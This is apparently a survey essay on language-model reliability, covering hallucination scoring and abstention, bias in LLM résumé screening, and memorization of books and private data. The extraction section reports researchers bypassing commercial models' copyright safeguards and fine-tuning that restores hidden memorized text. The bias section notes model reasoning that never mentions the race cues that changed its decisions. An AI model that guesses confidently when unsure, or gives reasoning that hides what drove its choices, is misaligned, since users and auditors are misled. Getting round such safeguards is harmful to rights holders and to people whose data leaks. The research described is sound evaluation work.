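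The evidence for this second half of the argument is weaker than the mathematics behind the first. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Its confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. This fits the theory but covers only one model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more specific mechanism, pointing out that some developers use benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of math problems, for training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning then gives no reward to any response without the right number, so it directly discourages abstention. A benchmark used only to rank models can discourage abstention only through the developer's choices.

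A developer can also make the opposite choices. OpenAI faced the same leaderboards when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains on half of the questions in SimpleQA. The company does not say which training change produced the difference from o4-mini, so comparing the two models illustrates the problem but does not test the explanation.

### Stating the penalty in advance

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

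*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. At 75% the penalty is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2. A model that is 60% sure should answer under the first rule and abstain under the other two. For OpenAI's pair, the ranking reverses at a threshold of only about 4%.

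The American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold for answering openly, because one more specialist test would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. When a test states its penalty, a single model can adjust its caution to match and do best under every penalty. Otherwise, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others. SimpleQA's ordinary accuracy score has no such penalty, and o4-mini might have abstained more often if its instructions had included one.

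### Error rates in late 2026

Since late 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has run a benchmark with a penalty of 1, so the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, is about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

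The company also publishes a "hallucination rate," which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for the Google model and warns that this does not mean 91% of its answers are false. The model got about 54% of the questions right, so the share of wrong answers was closer to 42%.

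The table converts published scores into shares of all questions. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Artificial Analysis in the spring of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers the September models, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also by Artificial Analysis, covers the most recent model.

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered |
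|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | late 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | late 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026, revised test | 79% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 are closer in accuracy than OpenAI's pair, but their error rates still differ by ten points. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are two points apart in accuracy and about 15 points apart in error rate. The pattern is therefore not limited to OpenAI's example or to models from one company.

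The top models now make far fewer errors, partly because they know more. When Claude Fable 5.2 fails to give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time (12 questions out of 21). Gemini 4 Carbon does so only 4% of the time at its medium setting. It led the benchmark at its October launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The revised test has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

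### The price of abstaining

Someone who gets "I don't know" to every second question may become frustrated and switch to a model that always answers, and may not notice how often that model is wrong. Abstaining can also lose correct answers, when the model's best guess would have been right. Gemini 4 Argon got 13 points fewer right than GPT-6 Astra, though some of that gap may be a difference in knowledge. Their net scores are almost the same, 42 and 43, and Argon becomes the better choice only when an error does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Almost any user would want o4-mini to be more cautious, but a reasonable user could choose either Argon or Astra.

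Scoring rules can also reward too much abstention. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 they tested. That score would be far behind today's leaders, but the hallucination rate alone is still easy to game by declining to answer. At one point in 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a model with only a billion parameters. A model that small can hardly have known most of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it would have got wrong.

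Artificial Analysis now gives errors some weight in its main ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had urged. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. But this formula can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one that it now leaves blank. It would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or by about 2.9 points. The ranking would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, so the model's total would fall. A simple penalty for each wrong answer avoids this.

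But no single penalty suits every use, as Kalai and colleagues concede. This is the best reason for stating the threshold in the prompt, where each application can choose its own. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date that is off by a day counts the same as one off by a century, and SimpleQA marks a false answer wrong even if the answer is hedged. Web search helps with many factual questions, but when a search is inconclusive, accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess.

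### Answers that change with the prompt

A threshold works only if a model's confidence tracks whether it is right. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how stable models' answers are when the prompt changes but the question does not. They shuffled the order of the options in Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy and Llama3-8B-Instruct 34.6%, and neither model's accuracy changed much between orderings. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its choice at least once on 61% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

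As with the medical images of Lockfisch and colleagues, a question counts as changed if even one of its answers changes. Rewording had a similar effect to reordering. On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, each of the six models in the main results changed at least one answer on more than a third of the questions when they were paraphrased. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers did not check that every one kept the original meaning.

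Ganesh and colleagues distinguish errors that appear only with some prompts from errors that persist. If a model gives a different answer each time, a user who asks twice will notice that something is wrong. Repeating the question does not expose a persistent error, and neither does measuring the model's confidence. The researchers tested four common hallucination detection methods on three benchmarks. The methods' scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, none of the four methods separated right answers from wrong ones. A confidence threshold would probably let many such errors through, because a model can assign high confidence to a misconception.

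Giving the models relevant documents made more of their answers both stable and correct. It also introduced a source of instability, since rewording a question could change which documents the search returned.

These models are all older open ones, and the tests were multiple-choice, so the percentages may not carry over to current chatbots. Newer models are not perfectly consistent either. The best model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

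## Résumé screening: equal accuracy, unequal treatment of groups

When a company uses a language model to sort job applications, it matters which applicants the errors affect as well as how many errors there are. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and 250 in each group are qualified. Two screeners each get 800 of the 1,000 decisions right. The first wrongly accepts 50 people and wrongly rejects 50 in each group, so it selects 250 from A and 250 from B. The second wrongly accepts 100 people from A and wrongly rejects 100 from B, so it selects 350 from A and 150 from B.

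The problem shows up in the selection ratio, which is the selection rate of the less-selected group divided by that of the more-selected group. The ratio is 50%/50% = 1.0 for the even-handed screener and 30%/70% ≈ 0.43 for the other. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would not reveal the problem, because both screeners are 80% accurate within A and within B.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring procedure may discriminate. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the rule as the dominant American legal test for unequal impact, while *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats the 0.8 line as a heuristic. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday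 must face a class action alleging that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Audits of models with similar accuracy

Researchers who audit hiring models have generally not set out to compare equally accurate models. But a few measured both accuracy and bias, and some of the models they tested had similar accuracy.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, used about 10,000 real applications with known outcomes. They removed names and other personal details, had each model score the applicants, and counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful applicant above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Five of the language models had an AUC of 0.76, compared with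 0.5 for guessing.

| Model (AUC 0.76) | Selection ratio, gender | Selection ratio, race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 |
| o4-mini | 0.881 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.928 | 0.689 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 |

All five models pass the four-fifths rule for gender but fail it for race, where the ratio compares the least and most selected of seven groups. Anzenberg and colleagues give margins of error of 0.04 to 0.08 for other race ratios, so the top three models are indistinguishable, but o3-mini is probably worse. Both GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick selected Asian applicants at the highest rate. GPT-4o selected Hispanic applicants at 94% of its rate for Asian applicants, and Llama 4 Maverick at 71% of its own. Some of this difference may arise because GPT-4o selected about 68% of all applicants and Llama 4 Maverick about 54%. The ratio tends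 toward 1 as a screener selects more people.

Although the models had identical AUCs, they may have made different numbers of errors at the cutoff, because AUC measures how well a model ranks applicants. Because the applicants were real, differences in their experience may explain part of the race ratios. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report that the company's model was fairer and more accurate than all the language models.

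In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unknown qualifications by constructing pairs of résumés. In some pairs, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more, so the right choice was clear. In others, the candidates were equally qualified and differed only in signs of race or gender, so the right response was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Google's Gemma 3 12B picked the better candidate 96% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 97% of the time. But when the candidates were equally qualified, Claude declined to choose 95% of the time and Gemma only 37% of the time.

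These two models have similar accuracy on that one test, but not in general. For nurse practitioner jobs, Gemma picked the better candidate 84% of the time and Claude 93%. When the researchers reworded the prompt by hand, Gemma's accuracy on the engineering jobs fell to 69%, and the share of cases where it declined to choose between equally qualified candidates rose to 89%. A model that chooses arbitrarily between equally qualified candidates also doesn't necessarily favor any group. When Castleman and colleagues required models to choose, several selected White men least often, while GPT-5's selections were nearly even.

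*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 400 pairs of jobs and résumés, each in 80 versions. Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both reached an AUC of about 0.90, and changing the applicant's name had no measurable effect on either model's scores. Changing the applicant's college, for example from an Ivy League school to a historically Black one, affected Llama 3's scores in 20% of occupations and Llama 3.1's in 40%. But the effects were tiny, averaging at most about 0.03 points on a ten-point scale for Llama 3.1.

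### Changing only the name

Most hiring audits measure bias without measuring accuracy. They use a method from labor economics, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Gao and colleagues applied it to 14 models, using 6,006 real job postings. They asked each model to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview, and compared its answers for 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a distinctively White or distinctively Black name. For 13 of the models, they also compared 48,048 pairs with a male and a female name.

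The table gives the difference in the rate of "yes" answers, in percentage points. Positive numbers favor White or male candidates, and a dagger marks a gap that chance could explain.

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
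| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

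Only the oldest model favored White and male candidates. The newer ones favored Black and female candidates or showed no clear preference. Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule easily. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which approved roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79.

A gap that passes the rule can still be harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted about 92% of White candidates and 90% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.98. But its rejection rates were about 8% and 10%, so a Black candidate was about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

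A small race gap can hide many changed decisions, just as a small change in accuracy can hide many flips. GPT-oss-120b approved only the White candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black candidate in 1,421. These counts nearly cancel out, but swapping the name changed the decision in about 12% of pairs. For Gemma 4 31B, which has a larger race gap, swapping the name changed the decision in only 2% of pairs. Some of these changes may not be due to race, since two names from the same group might also get different decisions.

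Other audits have found a different direction of bias than Gao and colleagues did, even for the same model. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT and found differences of one to two percentage points in the chance of being hired. They later extended the test to five models, which scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. In their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models favored women and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

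GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men with the same qualifications, White women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, these small differences would raise Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. Reporting results by race alone would partly hide this pattern, because Black women scored higher than White men and Black men scored lower. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men, while Iso and colleagues found no clear gender or racial bias in it.

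Which group a model favors can also depend on what it is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. On average, every model's estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini, which was more likely to offer women an interview in the audit by Gao and colleagues, estimated men's salaries $899 higher. However, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as name. For example, a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager." In a follow-up on 300 résumés, such wording affected every model's estimates, while the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only four of the eight cases.

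### What models learn, and what post-training changes

Pretraining text links names and groups with occupations, and the seed experiments on gender shortcuts showed how strongly a model can rely on such links. Post-training may suppress or even reverse the effects of these links. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates, and suggested that developers' efforts to correct bias were responsible. Gao and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their own results.

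*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found the opposite pattern in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by their closeness to a job description. HR Dive reports that these models favored White-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reanalyzed one of them, picking the top 50 candidates each time, and found an average selection ratio of 0.76. Developers don't usually train embedding models to avoid biased answers, so this contrast fits the post-training explanation. But the evidence is indirect, and Gao and colleagues had only one model from before 2024. A proper test would audit the same model before and after post-training.

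Post-training may also reduce bias triggered by open signs of identity more than bias triggered by indirect ones, such as dialect. The best-known early evidence is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Keita and colleagues note that fairness instructions in that research hid bias only on the surface.

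Later studies have found similar weaknesses with other indirect cues. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models that take spoken input treated people less fairly when gender or accent was audible in a voice than when it was stated in text. The best models could usually identify the cue when asked, and responded appropriately when it was written down, so failure to detect the cue does not explain the difference.

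In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. The only signs of identity were languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages, and they tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest. By contrast, most name-based US audits of recent models found that the models favored minorities or treated them equally. This may be because developers have trained more against familiar American biases than against those of other countries, but the studies also differ in their cues and tasks.

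### Bias that appears with realistic prompts

A model that shows little bias in a simple test may show more when the prompt resembles a real hiring process. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with short prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details from public careers pages, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's interview rate was 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates, up from about 2 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

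Whenever bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing Meta's statements about diversity did not eliminate it. Asking for reasoning before the answer eliminated the bias, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

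Indirect cues don't always work against minority candidates. When the researchers signaled race through an alumni group, models favored candidates from historically Black colleges.

Karvonen and Marks then reduced the bias by editing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They averaged the activations for texts about White candidates and for texts about Black candidates. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length one, and the point halfway between them along that direction gives a neutral value *b*. During screening, they replaced every activation *v* with

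*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

For example, if the average is 4 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, every activation moves to 3 along this direction and stays the same in all others. They did the same for gender.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every open model they tested. Mistral Small's MMLU score barely changed, from 79.92% to 79.82%. Its original and edited versions therefore score almost the same on a general benchmark but have very different racial gaps in the same realistic task. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies' models, because the edit is the only difference between the two versions. However, the edit lowered Gemma 3 12B's MMLU score by 3.7 points.

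### One candidate at a time or two side by side

Some of the disagreement between audits may come from the form of the question. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (June 2026), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues converted existing bias tests into two formats. In one, a model answers a question about a single person, such as "Should the school hire Mary?" In the other, it must choose between Mary and James, with nothing in the prompt to make either the better candidate.

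They measured bias as the rate at which a model favors one group minus the rate at which it favors the other, so 0 means parity and 1 means the model always favors the same group. In scenarios that offer someone an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0 when it judged women and men separately. When it compared them side by side, it scored 0.77 in favor of women, choosing the woman nearly nine times in ten. Qwen3-30B scored 0.04 in both formats. An auditor who used only separate questions would have found almost no difference in bias between these models.

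A forced choice can magnify a weak preference. Suppose a model would approve Mary 99% of the time and James 98% of the time. If it always breaks ties in Mary's favor, it will choose her in every direct comparison. This would also explain why Marcuzzi and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer.

Asking the models to reason step by step made the side-by-side bias worse. When given a neutral option, the models avoided many choices, but the choices they did make were still skewed. The pattern held across 19 models, and larger models tended to show more bias in comparisons.

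Tan and colleagues found a smaller effect of format. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 0.065 when models chose between two résumés and 0.063 when they scored each one separately. But their models compared each candidate only with a neutral résumé, so they never had to choose between groups. The order of the groups still changed, with Indian and Malay women ranking above men from the same groups in the paired test and below them in the scoring test.

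### Why fairness measures conflict

Auditors also disagree about what a fair result is. The four-fifths rule compares the groups' selection rates, whereas the equal opportunity measure compares the shares of qualified applicants selected from each group. A screener can satisfy one and violate the other when the groups differ in how many applicants are qualified. For example, 300 of 500 applicants in group A might be qualified but only 150 of 500 in group B. A screener that selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups would satisfy equal opportunity. It would still violate the four-fifths rule, because it would select 56% of group A but only 38% of group B, which is less than four-fifths of group A's rate.

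| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 240 of 300 | 120 of 150 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 40 of 200 | 70 of 350 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

This screener gives qualified people in both groups the same chance, but its selection ratio is 0.68. The conflict is general. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, and the screener selects a share *t* of qualified and *f* of unqualified applicants, the group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. With the same *t* and *f* for both groups, their selection rates differ by

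(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)(*t* − *f*),

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the qualified shares of A and B. This is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified applicants or the screener cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones (*t* = *f*). The last row of the table shows a further conflict, since being selected is weaker evidence of being qualified in group B.

An employer could raise the selection ratio to 0.8 by lowering the score cutoff for group B until the screener selected 224 of its members. Applicants with the same score would then get different decisions depending on their group. Supporters of equal selection rates can reply that past discrimination affects who gets the experience that employers count as a qualification. Someone who favors equal opportunity can answer that an employer has to fill the job from its current applicants.

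Changing only the name avoids this dispute because the qualifications stay identical, but it cannot detect unequal treatment that comes from other parts of the résumé. *PopResume* (2026) therefore proposes dividing a gap between groups into a part due to job-relevant qualifications, which the law permits, and a part due to stand-ins for race or gender, which it does not. Someone still has to decide which résumé details are qualifications and which are stand-ins, and a single line can be both. Tan and colleagues used membership in a robotics club as a sign that an applicant was male, but they acknowledge that an employer could reasonably read it as evidence of technical interest.

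## Privacy: models that reproduce training text or repeat what users told them

An employer with a fair screening model still has to trust it with applicants' personal details. Language models leak private information in two main ways. They can reproduce text from their training data, such as an email address that someone posted online. They can also disclose what a user told them for a good reason to someone who should not have it. A change that reduces one kind of leak may increase the other, as compression did with Llama 2.

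### How researchers measure memorization

A model has memorized a passage if it stores the text well enough to reproduce it nearly word for word. Getting the model to produce that text is called extraction. Most of the evidence comes from books, because researchers can compare a model's output with the original.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, studied models that anyone can download. They gave each model a short stretch of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 tokens come to about 37 words. If the model gives the first correct token a probability of *p*₁, the second *p*₂ and so on, the probability of the whole continuation is

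*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

Small differences compound quickly in such a product.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 2 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 |

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if *P* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In ordinary prose, several words would often fit, so a model that has not memorized a passage rarely stays near that level for long. To check the threshold, they tested the Llama models on books published after the models were trained. No passage in one such novel reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

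### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The researchers ran this test across the full text of 200 books. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. The table shows the share of each book's text in at least one memorized passage, for four models with 67 to 72 billion parameters.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 2 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek V1 67B |
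|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 36.4% | 58.2% | 12.0% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81.2% | 71.2% | 30.6% | 12.5% |
| *On Liberty* | 90.8% | 49.7% | 80.5% | 9.5% |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 72.7% | 15.0% | 33.9% | 4.4% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Llama 3.1 memorized the most of every famous book in the table, but the order of the other models depends on the book. Qwen memorized more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 2 did but much less of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The models are similar in size but not matched on accuracy, so the table shows how widely memorization varies but cannot show that it varies among equally accurate models.

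An average memorization rate can hide books that a model has memorized almost completely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. It had also memorized little of most of the 200 books taken from that collection, including *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the writers suing Meta. Yet it had memorized practically everything Orwell wrote in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the missing fifth of that file includes an editor's foreword and an appendix. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it regenerated almost the entire 304-page book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1.

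A low memorization figure is weaker evidence than a high one, because a longer prompt can reveal more memorized text. When researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B longer excerpts from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to continue, the measured share of memorized text rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

### Why some models memorize more

Larger models usually memorize more, though this doesn't hold for every book. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorized 2.6% of *Harry Potter*, while the 70-billion-parameter version had memorized 96.3%.

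How a model is trained also affects how much it memorizes. Meta trained every Llama model in the study on the same collection of books, but the largest Llama 1 model tested memorized 35% of *Harry Potter*, Llama 2 70B memorized 36%, and Llama 3 70B memorized 94%. The comparison does not show which change in training caused the increase.

Repeated text in the training data also causes memorization. The seven largest models in the study, from four companies, had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear on many websites. Microsoft's developers left whole copyrighted books out of Phi 4's training data, but the model could still continue a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, which were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Developers can reduce this kind of memorization by removing duplicate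 text before training.

### What safeguards hold back

Companies that sell access to a model add safeguards against copying. Post-training teaches the model to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and a filter outside the model can stop an answer that matches a protected work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly word-for-word stretches of at least 100 words. By that standard, the models reproduced these shares of the first *Harry Potter* book:

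- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 95.8%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 76.8%
- Grok 3: 70.3%
- GPT-4.1: 4.0%

Gemini and Grok complied when asked to continue the book, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and report single runs, so they warn against reading the figures as a ranking of risk. The models are also not matched on accuracy. Most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. The run that produced nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, far more than a copy of the book.

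GPT-4.1's low figure reflects a refusal to continue after the first chapter, and it still amounts to about 3,200 words. A refusal is also poor evidence of what a model has stored. Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after post-training, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same books. The earlier version readily reproduced book text, while the later one reproduced hardly any. Further training on another author's novels brought most of it back. Liu and colleagues conclude that post-training hides memorized text without removing it. Post-training similarly left stereotyped associations in place in OLMo 2. The two Llama versions are not matched on benchmark accuracy, but their shared pretraining makes this a cleaner comparison than one between different companies' models.

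The paper is better known for claiming that, after such training, three commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026) rejects this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The figure counts every match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens to rule out coincidence. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could produce some matches by rearranging words from the summaries.

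A control experiment supports this criticism. After GPT-4o was trained on machine-written stories, its score on *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest match stayed at 18 words. In the experiments that tested models on authors they had not been fine-tuned on, 77% of the matched words were in stretches of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in stretches of 50 or more, according to Liu and colleagues' own breakdown.

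Cooper accepts that further training can bring memorized text back, and that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. A measure that overcounts would raise the scores of both versions of Llama, so overcounting alone does not explain the gap between them.

### Why accuracy need not reveal memorization

Suppose one model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, and another gives each 90%. Both rank the correct token first every time, so both would score 100% on a test of next-token prediction. But if they choose tokens at random according to these probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, the first will reproduce the whole passage in 61% of attempts and the second in 0.5%.

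Exam questions are an even poorer measure of memorization. A model can know which street Harry Potter's relatives live on without being able to recite the sentence that mentions it. Removing duplicates from the training data still leaves one copy of each text, from which the model can learn the same facts. A filter that blocks long copied passages doesn't affect multiple-choice answers.

Size is an exception, because larger models generally score higher and memorize more. A buyer who picks the larger, more accurate of two models may therefore get the one that has memorized more. But size leaves much of the variation unexplained, since models of similar size ranged from 12% to 96% for *Harry Potter*.

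### From famous books to private people

A famous novel is a poor stand-in for a private person's data, because many websites quote *Harry Potter* while someone's home address may appear on a single page. If repetition drives memorization, the book studies will overstate the risk to private individuals. The very low figures for most of the 200 books support this view, as does the average of 0.6%, much of which probably comes from well-known works.

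Some evidence suggests that differences between models are not limited to famous books. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) tested older models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and found that OPT 6.7B reproduced more of them than Llama 7B, which is nearly the same size. However, web text also contains many duplicates, and the two models are not matched on accuracy. Asante and colleagues came closer to the privacy question by testing email addresses, and the uncompressed Llama 2 reproduced all or part of a few percent of them.

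The book studies could also miss private data that a model has memorized. Researchers require a 50-token match because a short run of ordinary words may match by chance. A ten-digit phone number is much shorter, yet a model is very unlikely to guess it, and a single correct number can harm its owner. The studies show that models differ greatly in what they store, but their percentages don't measure the risk to private individuals.

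### The right information for the wrong person

In the second kind of leak, the model is supposed to have the information. An assistant that manages a calendar needs access to the details of a medical appointment, but it should not mention them to a colleague who asks for a meeting. Secrecy alone is a poor standard here, because an assistant that never used the information would be useless.

*Contextual integrity*, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Whether a flow is proper depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may tell a nurse about a patient's pregnancy but may not tell the patient's employer. The fact is the same in both cases, so an assistant cannot protect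 privacy just by recognizing sensitive words. A good test has to check both that the assistant shares information with the right people and that it withholds it from the wrong ones.

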